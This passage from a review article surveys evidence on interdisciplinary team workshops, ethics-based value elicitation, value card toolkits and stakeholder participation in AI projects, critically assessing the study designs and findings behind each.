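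A reviewer of their article pointed out that the team could simply run the model twice. Laursen and colleagues reply that whoever is paying for the study may insist on one answer, and that a modeller who thinks it morally wrong to discount the future may refuse to put her name to the other result. They list five things such a team can do:

1. It can give up and dissolve.
2. It can dodge the problem by changing the project, for example by predicting only the physical damage and leaving the costs to somebody else.
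3. It can select one side's values and work with those.
4. It can compromise, with each side giving something up.
5. It can integrate the values, which means working out a new position that grows out of the old ones.

A good discussion makes it more likely that the team will understand these options when it chooses among them. It doesn't give the members a reason to prefer one, and in practice a senior colleague may choose for them. At the Örebro repair shop, the union and the railway could have spent years clarifying what they meant by "efficient work" without giving the repair workers any more influence over it. Workshops are therefore well suited to clearing up differences of vocabulary and meaning. They can also reveal a conflict of interest, but settling it usually takes bargaining or a decision by someone with authority.

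### How a Toolbox workshop works

The Toolbox dialogue method deals mainly with differences of meaning and unstated assumptions. It began at the University of Idaho, where graduate students in mixed research teams prompted a 2005 seminar on the philosophical problems of interdisciplinary research. Hubbs and colleagues report that more than 370 teams took part in workshops over the following 15 years. The method's rationale is that philosophers have long experience of asking what people assume about knowledge, evidence and values, and that their questions are general enough not to belong to any one participant's discipline.

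A full workshop lasts three or four hours and goes like this:

1. Beforehand, the organisers prepare a questionnaire, often with the team's leaders. It consists of several modules, each with a core question such as "Do values negatively influence scientific research?" and a handful of statements about it. One statement in that module is "Value-neutral scientific research is possible."
2. Participants fill in the questionnaire alone. They mark how far they agree with each statement on a five-point scale, or say that they don't know.
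3. They discuss their answers for 60 to 90 minutes. They can start anywhere and follow whatever interests them, and the facilitator mostly stays in the background.
4. They do a task together that builds on the discussion, such as drawing a map of the concepts in their project.

Participants usually also fill in the questionnaire again at the end, which lets researchers compare the two sets of answers.

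The questionnaire is mainly meant to start an argument, though it looks like an opinion survey. An early version asked open questions, which participants were reluctant to engage with. They found it easier to say "I put a 3, what did you put?" and go on from there. *Developing a Scientific Virtue-Based Approach to Science Ethics Training*, which describes a version for teaching research ethics, explains that when people rate the statements on their own, they also have to think about their own view before they hear anyone else's.

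Some of the statements are deliberately extreme or vague. O'Rourke (2013), in *Structured Dialogue to Uncover Research Assumptions*, tells participants that the organisers won't define any terms, because working out what the words mean is part of the exercise. Suppose a doctor on an AI project rates the statement "Scientific research must be hypothesis driven" a 5, and an engineer rates it a 2. The engineer explains that she doesn't start from a theory of which symptoms matter, because the model finds the patterns. The doctor asks how she would know that a pattern wasn't an accident, and she says that she tests the model on patients it hasn't seen. He might then realise that she does test something much like a hypothesis, only later than he would. He might also decide that her test isn't strict enough, which would be useful to know before the project starts.

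### What the Toolbox studies measured

*How to talk to strangers* (Schnapp, Rotschy and colleagues, 2012) reports the figure that supporters cite most often. In workshops for scientists and engineers, 85% of participants said that the session had made a positive difference to their awareness of their teammates' knowledge, opinions or scientific approach. According to O'Rourke's slides, 139 people completed the assessments. They answered about two weeks after the workshop, so the result reflects more than a good mood at the end of the session. But the question was easy to answer positively, because anyone who spends an hour hearing what colleagues think about science will probably learn at least one of their opinions.

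Schnapp and colleagues also tried a version of the questionnaire for teams that turn medical research into treatments. Between the start and the end of the workshop, 35% of the answers changed substantially, which they present as a sign that the workshops had an impact, but the kind of impact is unclear. A participant who moves from "agree" to "disagree" may have learned something from a colleague, given in to a more confident one, or started to read the statement differently. The percentage also doesn't show whether the team's views moved closer together or further apart. And because the statements are ambiguous, some answers would probably change even without a workshop. A comparison group that filled in the questionnaire twice, with only a short break in between, would show how many.

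Robinson and Gonnerman (2020) give better evidence in *Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue*. They ran their analysis on data from only some of the 20 workshops they drew on, which were held with interdisciplinary teams of scientists. They reported an improvement in "group metacognition", which is how accurately participants judge whether the members of their team hold similar views.

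They could measure this because each module ends with the statement "The members of this team have similar views concerning [this] core question." Participants rate it, like the other statements, before and after the discussion. Suppose that half of a team thinks value-neutral science is possible and the other half doesn't. A member who agrees with the statement before the discussion is wrong. If she disagrees with it afterwards, her judgement has improved, even though the team is still just as divided. Robinson and Gonnerman found that far fewer people answered "I don't know" to these statements after the workshop, and that the ratings people did give were more accurate.

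The researchers could compare what people believed about their team with what the team's members had actually said. This comparison directly addresses the problem the Toolbox method was designed to solve, which is that people don't know how they differ. It is also more informative than asking participants whether they learned anything.

There is still reason for caution, because the researchers did not compare these teams with any that held no workshop. Participants also often begin by reading out their scores, so their accuracy may come mostly from hearing the numbers, which a team could exchange by email in ten minutes. To find out what the philosophical dialogue adds, researchers would need to compare teams that talk with teams that only see each other's answers.

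Robinson and Gonnerman also found that participants formed opinions on questions they'd had no opinion on before. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one if a team is about to decide how to treat evidence. But some people may take a position because they were asked for one on a form, and then feel they should defend it.

Most of these researchers helped to develop the Toolbox method. To get an outside view, the initiative commissioned an external evaluation, which appeared in 2017. Laursen and colleagues, who are themselves members of the initiative, report these results:

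| Statement about the workshop | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| I felt free to present a view that differed from others' | 93% |
| The conversation was an open exchange of thoughts and ideas | 89% |
| I am better able to identify my own research worldview | 83% |
| I am better able to identify the worldviews others express | 75% |
| It improved communication in my group | 74% |
| It improved collaboration in my group | 64% |

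The less directly a statement concerns the conversation itself, the fewer respondents agree with it. This pattern makes the answers more believable, since people who only wanted to be polite would probably have agreed with everything. It also fits the view that the workshops help people see their differences more than deal with them. Even so, 64% is a respectable figure for a one-afternoon event, if the respondents were right about their own groups.

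Laursen and colleagues similarly think there is strong evidence that the dialogues help teams identify their values, less evidence that they show which differences will cause trouble, and little evidence about whether they help teams settle anything. Researchers who have read the transcripts have found participants examining their own assumptions, taking up other people's perspectives and, at times, combining their ideas into something new, but nobody has established whether these combinations included their values.

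The format explains some of this. When Laursen and colleagues wrote, the joint task at the end usually lasted about ten minutes and produced a flip chart of ideas but no binding decision. A 90-minute discussion is unlikely to bring out everything a team disagrees about, particularly if its leaders helped choose the topics. In interviews for the external evaluation, participants said that the session wasn't enough and asked for other tools to help them deal with the differences it had revealed. Laursen and colleagues recommend holding regular discussions, recording what the team decides and checking later whether it has acted on those decisions.

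### Whether everyone gets heard

A team can only learn about differences that people are willing to mention. It is encouraging that 93% felt free to disagree, but one respondent to the external evaluation wanted facilitators to "restrain the more obnoxious" participants from dominating. Light facilitation lets the team choose its own subjects, but the loudest members can end up choosing for everyone. Some disciplines also have more status than others, so in a medical AI project, a nurse who disagrees with a consultant about what counts as evidence risks more than the consultant does. When a reader of Hubbs and colleagues' article asked about power, Stephen Crowley of the Toolbox group answered that having a seat at the table is not the same as being listened to.

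Ratings from a session on AI in health care show why organisers should ask about this in more than one way. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which 17 patients and family members discussed five uses of AI, such as software that takes notes during an appointment. Participants worked in groups of two to four for most of the discussion and then filled in an evaluation form. Fifteen of the 17 gave the top mark of five for how much say they felt they had, but only seven gave a five when asked whether the opinions of all the different stakeholders present had been taken into consideration. On that second question, six gave a four, three gave a three and one gave a two.

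If the organisers had asked only the first question, they could have reported that nearly everyone was fully satisfied. Participants knew how much they had been able to say, but had to judge from other people's faces and remarks whether they felt the same. Someone who talked a great deal may have had plenty of influence and also noticed that her neighbour hardly spoke. The second question may also have made people think about what would happen to the opinions after the session, which they could not know.

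The result is weak evidence about relations between disciplines, because the participants had all come as patients or relatives, although the team running the session was multidisciplinary. Some participants asked for more primary care providers to attend in future. That would make the session a better test of mutual understanding, but it might also make it harder for the patients to speak freely. In a mixed workshop it would be useful to report the answers to both questions separately for each profession, because an average would hide a difference such as the doctors all feeling heard and the nurses not.

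### Evidence from other kinds of team training

Researchers have evaluated other team workshops in much the same way as the Toolbox. Mayowski, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *Developing a team science workshop for early-career investigators*, taught 30 young researchers from medicine, nursing, bioengineering and public health how to recruit a team, run meetings and handle difficult conversations. Twenty-five of them rated their own skills and confidence before and after the two-day course. Their ratings rose significantly on 24 of the 26 items, and the other two items had the highest ratings before the course.

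The improvement is consistent, but the participants filled in the second form as the course ended, before they had gone back to their teams and tried to run a meeting. They may also have misjudged themselves both times. *Team science training for clinical and translational scientists* (2025) notes that novices in medicine and psychology tend to overestimate their competence because they lack the skill to recognise a poor performance. Self-ratings could therefore fall after a good workshop that showed participants they ran meetings less well than they had thought, or rise after a bad one that made them feel like experts.

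The method had not changed much by 2025. In *Optimizing an evidence based team building intervention for dissemination* (2025), Betsy Rolland and two colleagues evaluated Collaboration Planning, a 90-minute session in which a new research team discusses the most common causes of conflict, including authorship, communication and project management. Members of 11 teams assessed themselves before and after the session. They reported being clearer and more confident about every team process measured except authorship, and 91% found the session valuable and useful.

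Authorship, the exception, decides who gets credit, and scientists' careers depend on credit, so it is a clear case of what Carlile would call a difference of interest. Two researchers can agree on what a first author is and still both want to be one. Eleven teams are too few to conclude much from, but if larger studies found the same pattern, it would support the view that talking helps most where people have misunderstood each other and least where they are competing.

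In a review published in February 2026, *What Team Science leaders really want*, Rolland, Glauber and colleagues searched for methods of improving scientific teamwork on behalf of a network of American medical research centres. They accepted any method that someone had tried with scientists and evaluated at least once, even if the only evidence was that participants were satisfied. They found five, including the Toolbox and Collaboration Planning. To their knowledge, nobody had rigorously tested any such method in real working conditions, more than 15 years after the first conference on team science.

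They then invited the centres to try the five methods. Thirteen applied, 12 interested in Collaboration Planning and only one in the Toolbox. The Toolbox group charges a fee, unlike the others, and the centres preferred methods that seemed to need less time and money, so these numbers don't show that Collaboration Planning works better. But a method that few teams will use can't do much for collaboration, even if it leads to good conversations.

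Most controlled experiments on teamwork involve people doing well-defined jobs. In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996), Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues put 80 students in pairs at a flight simulator and taught half of the pairs about each other's tasks as well as their own. These pairs communicated better and flew better than the rest. Because the researchers assigned the training at random and measured performance, they could attribute the difference to the training. This supports the idea that knowing a partner's job helps people coordinate. But the students could learn each other's tasks in a short training session, which wouldn't be enough time for a doctor to learn machine learning. The students also didn't have to decide what counted as a good flight.

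A comparable trial with AI teams would assign some to a Toolbox workshop and others to an ordinary planning meeting of the same length. Months later, researchers could count how often each team had to redo work because people had misunderstood a requirement, since requirements are one area where Nahar and colleagues found problems. Chen and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for collaboration, whether between people or between people and AI. Two partners complement each other only if they achieve more together than the better one would alone. Members of a mixed team could understand each other very well and still fail this test, for instance if the doctors always deferred to the engineers.

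Some organisations have begun to follow teams for longer. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *Adapting Team Science Tools for AI Collaboration* describes how INVITE, an American AI institute, surveyed its scientists, educators and technologists over two years and used the results to change how the institute was run. Researchers can use repeated surveys to see whether an improvement lasts, but they need a comparison group to tell what caused it, since people who work together for two years usually get to know each other anyway.

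Trials with a comparison group would need many teams, and teams are hard to recruit. Rolland and colleagues mention that a recent attempt to enrol scientific teams in research on teamwork had a return rate of 1.8%. At that rate, researchers would have to approach more than 2,000 teams to get 40 for a trial.

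## Do value exercises find what ordinary product planning misses?

People who do a value exercise write down many harms and values that they left out of an ordinary product plan. It is less clear how much of this comes from the exercise and how much from extra time and extra questions. People also don't always act on what they find.

The most direct comparison is in *The Power of Ethics* (2023), a study from the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Bednar and Spiekermann asked 71 master's students in information systems to plan a product twice, first as a company would and then with questions taken from three ethical theories.

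### Planning the same product twice

Each student worked on one of three products. Twelve planned an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 planned a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. A year later, another 35 students planned a telemedicine system, in which a general practitioner makes a first diagnosis online and refers the patient to a specialist recommended by other doctors. The app and the bear were fictitious, but the telemedicine system belonged to a real start-up, whose chief executive presented it to the class. The telemedicine students worked in 18 teams and the others worked alone, so the researchers had 54 sets of ideas to compare.

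After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company intends to add to a product over time. They considered new technology, competitors and what they presumed users would need. Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmaps for the comparison because companies rely on them heavily. In one industry survey, 89% of product managers said maintaining the roadmap was one of their activities.

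Several weeks later, after another six hours of teaching, this time on ethics, the students answered three questions about the same product:

1. **Utilitarianism** judges actions by their consequences for everyone. What consequences could widespread use of the technology have for direct and indirect stakeholders?
2. **Virtue ethics** is about good character. Which virtues or vices could widespread use bring out in those people?
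3. **Deontology** is about duties. Which of your personal maxims, the rules you would want to see become a universal law, would widespread use support or harm?

For each answer, the students named the value at stake. They then suggested how the product's design could take account of it.

The researchers counted something as a "value idea" if it named or implied a value. An option to enlarge the text, for example, implies accessibility.

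| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 |

None of the students' roadmaps included a harm. More than half of the entries were plain features, such as a search engine, and the rest were benefits. The same students did think of harms when they answered the ethical questions, such as couriers becoming exhausted or inattentive, and children becoming less creative because they are always playing with a digital toy. Technical values, such as security and ease of use, made up more than 60% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but less than 8% of those in the ethical answers. The share of social values, such as community and human contact, rose from 2.4% in the roadmaps to 10.5% in the ethical answers.

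Neither method produced many ideas about the environment. The roadmaps contained no environmental values, and only about 14 of the 1,264 value ideas in the ethical answers (1.1%) were environmental. One of these was that bicycle deliveries could make a city greener. Bednar and Spiekermann call this a meagre result and don't know whether their instructions or the theories were responsible. Environmental sustainability is one of the thirteen values on Friedman and colleagues' list, so a team that went through the list would at least have had to consider it.

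### Where the extra ideas came from

Every student did the roadmap first. By the time they reached the ethical questions, they had known the product for weeks and had received twice as much teaching as when they did the roadmap.

Bednar and Spiekermann tried to correct for the order of the tasks by counting each idea only the first time a student had it. If someone wrote "privacy" on the roadmap and again under utilitarianism, it counted only for the roadmap. This rule makes the ethical questions look less productive than they were, but it doesn't remove the benefit of practice. A student who has spent weeks thinking about a teddy bear may notice things she missed on the first day, whatever the second task is. The researchers could have checked this by having half of the students start with the ethical questions. They acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and advise readers to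 treat their significance tests with caution.

The rule also affects their originality scores. They scored an idea as more original if fewer students had mentioned it, and the ethical answers scored 0.60, against 0.30 for the roadmaps. However, at least three-quarters of the students had put ease of use on their roadmaps, and it no longer counted if they mentioned it again in their ethical answers. Removing common ideas like this probably made the ethical answers look more original.

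The number of questions matters too. On average, the utilitarian question produced 9.33 new value ideas, the virtue question 5.94 and the duty question 2.50. The utilitarian question alone therefore produced less than twice as many value ideas as the roadmap, and the other two questions account for the rest of the threefold difference. The count also favours the ethical questions because students had to name a value beside each answer, while the researchers had to look for values in the roadmaps.

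Much the same applies to the harms. The ethical task told students to write down both benefits and harms, while the roadmap task told them to plan a product. The finding that the roadmaps contained no harms is still useful, since companies plan products this way every day. But people may not need utilitarianism to think of harms. To find out what the theories contribute, the researchers would have needed another group who were simply asked who the product could hurt and how.

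*Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023), a doctoral dissertation based on the same project, contains a hint about this. The telemedicine teams had to list direct and indirect stakeholders before they began their roadmaps. Their roadmaps mentioned an average of 3.94 groups, compared with about 1.5 for the other two products, and Bednar thinks the list may have made the difference. If so, a single instruction with no philosophy in it got the teams to consider more of the people affected. But the telemedicine roadmaps, like the others, mentioned no harms.

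The number of ideas is a poor measure of their quality, because it gives a courier's loss of ambition the same weight as a serious accident. Bednar and Spiekermann defend counting on the grounds that any value idea could be relevant later in the design process, but a company with 23 ideas still has to work out which ones matter.

A better test would be whether people doing the exercise foresee harms that later occur. The researchers modelled the courier app on Foodora, a delivery company that drew criticism in 2018 for low hourly wages and tough policies. Three of the 12 students who worked on the app named fairness when they considered its consequences. The published counts don't show whether any of them were thinking about pay.

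The participants were also students who received course credit for the tasks and later took an exam on them, so they had good reason to fill in every box. Experienced managers might put more into a roadmap and have less patience with questions about virtue. Spiekermann also had a stake in the outcome because she had developed a design method that uses the same three theories and informed ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

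### What each theory adds

In an earlier article, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann compared the answers to the three questions. Including repeated ideas, students had 583 value ideas about consequences, 386 about character and 295 about duties.

Participants gave the most varied answers to the question about consequences, covering economic and technical values as well as personal ones. They also raised many issues that people already read about in the news. At least a third of the participants working on each product mentioned health, privacy and profit.

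Of the 47 virtues students mentioned, 44 came up in answer to the question about virtues. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that people seldom think about character unless someone asks. Students wondered whether patients who could reach a doctor more easily would become more committed to looking after their health. They also wondered whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less brave, which a toy company would probably not consider when planning a product.

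The question about duties produced the fewest ideas, and many were repeats. More than half of the participants brought up privacy again. But this question also produced the highest share (57%) of values that are good in themselves and not just useful for something else, including freedom and equality. Students answered it last, when they had already used up many of their ideas, which may partly explain the low number. The order can't be the whole explanation, because duties also produced the fewest ideas in the researchers' pilot study, where different people answered each question.

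Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that design teams should use all three theories together. Judging by these numbers, a team with time for only one question would do best to ask about consequences. If it has time for two, the question about character is the more obvious addition, because it prompted ideas that students rarely reached any other way.

All three questions led students to think mainly about individuals. About half of the ideas under each theory concerned a person's own well-being or development, and only about a tenth of all ideas were about social values. Virtue ethics made no notable difference, even though Aristotle saw virtues as serving the community. According to the article, the questions are simplified versions of three Western theories, and Confucian or Buddhist ethics might draw attention to other things.

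The results also bear on the dispute over whether designers should start from a list of values. A 2019 review of 84 AI guidelines found 11 common themes. The students' answers covered all 11 for each product, except transparency for the teddy bear and environmental sustainability for the telemedicine system. So they missed little by working without a list. But information systems students have probably heard a lot about privacy and fairness, and may already have known many of the themes.

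### Finding a harm and investing anyway

The students said whether they would invest in the product, first after the roadmap and then after each ethical question. Bednar analysed these decisions in her dissertation. About 90% of those working on the courier app or the teddy bear would have invested after the roadmap, but only 50 to 60% would by the end, so many of them evidently took their own criticisms seriously.

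The telemedicine teams were less easily deterred from investing. All 18 wrote down possible harms, 16 of them in answer to all three questions. Thirteen teams would have invested after the roadmap. The number was the same after the questions about consequences and character, and 11 after the question about duties. Six teams were willing to invest every time.

Bednar read the teams' explanations. Some teams weighed harms against benefits, though their conclusions didn't always match their lists. Others mentioned only the benefits. One team had used virtue ethics to list eight benefits and 11 harms, including damage to patients' trust in their doctors. It recommended investing because of the benefits and didn't say why the harms were acceptable. Other teams dropped the ethical analysis and wrote about the future of medicine. One saw a "big opportunity" in being first to market.

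The two teams that refused to invest every time paid little attention to the ethics either. They mostly thought the product would fail commercially, and said so before and after finding the harms.

Bednar concludes that participants stayed optimistic and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written. That is a fair description of many telemedicine teams, but too sweeping for the other students. She suggests that the chief executive's live presentation may have won the telemedicine teams over. This is plausible, but those students also worked together, on a real product and with slightly different instructions, unlike the others.

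A follow-up study with 31 people suggests that telemedicine was the exception. They all planned the courier app, and each then analysed it using only one of the theories. The number willing to invest fell from 21 to 10. When Bednar asked them to imagine a version with all the improvements they had suggested, about 90% were willing to invest.

This could mean that the exercise worked as intended, and people found a problem, fixed it and went ahead. But they were judging their own improvements, which existed only on paper. A courier app designed to prevent exhaustion may still, in practice, send someone out for a twelfth hour of work.

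A team could also decide to invest after taking a harm seriously. An investor might reasonably accept some risk to privacy for the sake of patients who would otherwise see no doctor, and in this case the money was imaginary. But teams accepted harms without giving a reason, which is worrying.

Finding a value therefore doesn't ensure that a company will act on it. A company could hold a workshop, truthfully report that its staff had identified ten harms, and launch the product unchanged. Most companies also have someone like the chief executive who believes in the product and presents it well. As a precaution, a company could require the team to change the design in response to each harm or explain in writing why it accepts the harm. Someone with no stake in the launch could then judge the responses.

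### Tests of value toolkits

Design teams are more likely to use a set of cards than to spend six hours on moral philosophy, but there is even less evidence about what the cards achieve. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluations of such tools mainly cover usability. Only four of the publications it reviewed directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Usability is not a reliable sign of effectiveness, since a tool may be easy to use because it never interferes with anyone's work, and an effective tool may annoy its users by delaying a launch.

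Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues tested their AI concept envisioning toolkit in two stages. The kit includes the "Value–Tension Map", 24 cards about values and possible harms, and a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecasting and detecting.

In the first stage, 30 designers watched videos of an early version and rated it on a seven-point scale. They gave it 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many didn't want to leave their usual software for a separate website. They also disliked the sliders for scoring a design on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers moved the kit to an online whiteboard that designers already use, removed the sliders and added the map.

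In the second stage, 12 designers each used the new version in a session of about 90 minutes, half of it spent designing. One sketched an AI system that would suggest breaks to students when it detected stress. Placing the autonomy card beside another card made the designer realise that the system was taking a choice away from the student, so they restructured the whole idea. Another designer had given every resident a personalised feed of neighbourhood news. After using the map, they added a feed that everyone would see, because neighbours might otherwise end up living in separate worlds.

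These examples show that the cards can change a design while it is still easy to change, but not that the designers would have missed the problems without them, since nobody did the task without the cards. The task also asked for a design that would "center values such as autonomy, empathy, and well-being", or a similar set for the neighbourhood project, so a designer might well have worried about autonomy anyway.

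The researchers also report that designers who found the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who found them later (an average of 3.26 versus 1.84). They conclude that the timing of such prompts matters. But they don't report assigning designers to see the cards early or late, so the more reflective designers may have picked them up sooner. Designers who found the cards early also had more time left to revise. Whole-number counts from 11 or fewer people can't produce either average. The researchers may have averaged two observers' counts, but they don't explain the figures.

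*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) compared two card sets, one from Nokia and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seventeen early-career AI researchers spent half an hour with each set, listing what a team should do to make a health chatbot responsible. About half started with the Nokia set and the rest with the MIT set.

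| Card set | Ideas when used first | Ideas when used second |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia (20 cards) | 84, from 8 people | 69, from 9 people |
| MIT (7 cards) | 42, from 9 people | 35, from 8 people |

People had more ideas with the Nokia set than with the MIT set, whether they used it first or second, so the order can't explain the difference. The Vienna study didn't check for this. But the Nokia set also had almost three times as many cards, and people had fewer than eight ideas per card with it, compared with 11 for the MIT set. As in Vienna, people who got more prompts had more ideas, and nobody did the task without cards.

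Even a discussion without special materials may help. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents. The study concludes that this made participants more sensitive to ethical issues, but one participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics raised their awareness.

Several participants in Sadek and colleagues' workshops also found that the Nokia cards raised problems without helping to solve them. One, who knew little about the law, said the cards had only highlighted that ignorance. Everyone appreciated the examples and recommendations on the MIT cards, but some recommendations were so broad that they sounded like PhD projects. Another participant complained about repeatedly being asked "have you considered this?" when using a toolkit, when the answer is "no, and I didn't have time to". Participants wanted more practical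 help, such as software that would point out the problematic parts of their code.

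## Who takes part, and how much can they decide?

A value raised in a workshop changes a product only if somebody with authority acts on it, and participants seldom have that authority. In most AI projects that researchers have examined, the organisers choose who takes part, decide what to ask them and make the final decisions themselves.

### Degrees of influence

American officials faced the same complaint in the 1960s, when federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods promised to involve the residents. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had advised one of these programmes, Model Cities, on how to involve people.

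| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the votes | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise and officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans | Tokenism |
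| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the citizens | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens to show public support | Non-participation |

At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that the gathering was "participation in planning". They then asked for a show of hands on each part of a plan that the residents had not helped to write. For example, they asked who was for and who was against a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

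Surveys could mislead in a less obvious way when people answered without knowing their options. Poor mothers, for example, kept telling researchers that they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and they assumed they were more likely to get something small. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

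Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed shopping lessons because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that these shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the lessons and set up places to borrow money.

Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. Describing real programmes might take 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials are a united group. The same arrangement can also belong on different rungs, since an agency might hire poor residents for what they know or to keep them quiet.

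Delgado and colleagues use a shorter scale for AI projects, with four modes of participation. In the camera project, they might look like this:

- **Consult.** The company shows the mother three positions for the camera and asks which she prefers.
- **Include.** She discusses the three positions with the engineers, who chose them in advance.
- **Collaborate.** She and other parents work out several designs with the engineers, and the company picks one.
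- **Own.** The parents help decide how the project will run and what comes out of it, including whether there will be a camera at all.

Delgado and colleagues apply the scale separately to four questions: why the project needs participation, what participants can influence, who is involved and what form their involvement takes. A project can therefore score high on one and low on another. For instance, a workshop can be highly collaborative but cover only the colour of a button. The researchers want organisers to say beforehand how much influence they are offering, but don't claim that every project should hand over ownership.

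### What people get to decide in AI projects

In 2023 Delgado and colleagues applied this scale to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most of the projects consulted people on narrow choices. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its results. Only eight let them influence the model, for example which information it uses or how high its confidence score must be before it flags a case. Eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose.

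None of the projects studied let participants decide against using AI. However, the researchers had selected projects that were designing an AI system, so they would probably have missed any that participants had stopped.

Contact was also brief. Fewer than a quarter of the papers (18) described meeting the same people more than once, and only three projects involved members of the community from beginning to end. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that this is always true. A token session can use up people's time for someone else's benefit and give an organisation an excuse to offer them nothing more.

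*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a later and very different collection, an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, most from 2021 or later. The atlas records the stages at which people took part in each project, and a project can count at several stages.

| Stage | Projects with participation (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
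| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People helped to define the problem in almost two-thirds of these projects, but they helped to decide the system's purpose in only a tenth of the projects in the 2023 study. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence decisions, and he left out those that merely tested a product on users. The gap therefore doesn't show that practice improved that much in three years. Mushkani also warns that the atlas is not a census. He searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America and Europe.

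In both collections, despite their differences, people seldom take part in building the model. They did so in 10% of the older projects and, at the development stage, 7% of the newer ones. Some of this work may have gone unrecorded, but involving people is also technically difficult. Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to explain to participants what a design choice would do. Yet some of these choices, such as the cut-off in the heart patients' tool, matter a great deal to the people affected.

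Health projects also tend to stop early. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) began with 819 publications and found nine studies that met their criteria. Six identified values, but only two reached prototyping. The reviewers searched a single database for a period of about two years and included studies whose authors had never set out to use value-sensitive design, so the result is better evidence about health AI research than about the method.

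One of the nine studies involved a wide range of people. A Danish team designing a phone app to track the location of people with dementia held workshops with 41 people, including some with dementia, their relatives, volunteers, care staff and local officials. The participants, all of whom the team called "citizens", discussed how to balance safety against privacy. Many of the other studies involved only a single group. In one, 13 obstetricians talked about AI in their own work, and the main themes were usefulness and trust. Long and colleagues found little attention to organisational values such as the well-being of employees, or to social values such as justice. This may be partly because doctors asked about a tool naturally talk about whether they can rely on it.

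### What limits influence inside organisations

Companies have long involved users in software development, but mainly to make products that sell. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared this practice with the aims of participation set out in official and civil society guidance. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations, and 26 of these organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share out power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them.

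The developers' reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. Fifty-eight per cent said they did it to understand people's needs and 48% to make the product easier to use, while only 11% wanted to give a say to those the system affects. They also seldom involved people who were affected by the system but didn't use it. While 32% said their system affected such people, only 11% had involved them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public.

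Most outsiders joined once there was a prototype to test, when they could still change a screen but could hardly change the product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or with other people it affected. Managers or customers' managers usually set the objectives.

Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, summed up management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". They also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

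Ten volunteers can't show how common such pressure is. They also seemed more sympathetic to participation than most developers, so they may have been quicker to notice when managers ignored it. In the survey, Kallina and colleagues found that developers who expected to affect the public were no more likely to involve it, but only about five of the 130 had involved the public, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. The large gap between the people affected and the people involved is a more reliable finding.

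Public bodies don't have to make a profit, but their staff have other reasons to be cautious about involving the public. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) draws on interviews with eight civil servants and specialists who had worked on public engagement in British central government. The interviewer began with an unfinished story so that people could describe an imaginary department before talking about their own. Most described a culture in which officials feared opening their work to the public and the press. They also said engagement needs money, time and the support of senior staff.

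Some interviewees thought the government's enthusiasm for AI could make engagement more normal. Connected by Data recommends starting small, rewarding officials who do engagement work, and paying for independent evaluations. It also recommends bringing in specialists, but it offers such help itself, so readers may want to treat that suggestion with more caution.

The law can restrict participation too. A researcher who worked on public services told Delgado and colleagues that children affected by a system had no say in it because they could not legally make decisions.

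In both settings, the people who run the sessions often want to offer more influence than their superiors allow. This is a strong argument for rights that don't depend on a sympathetic manager, such as those the Norwegian unions won in the 1970s.

### Power in the room

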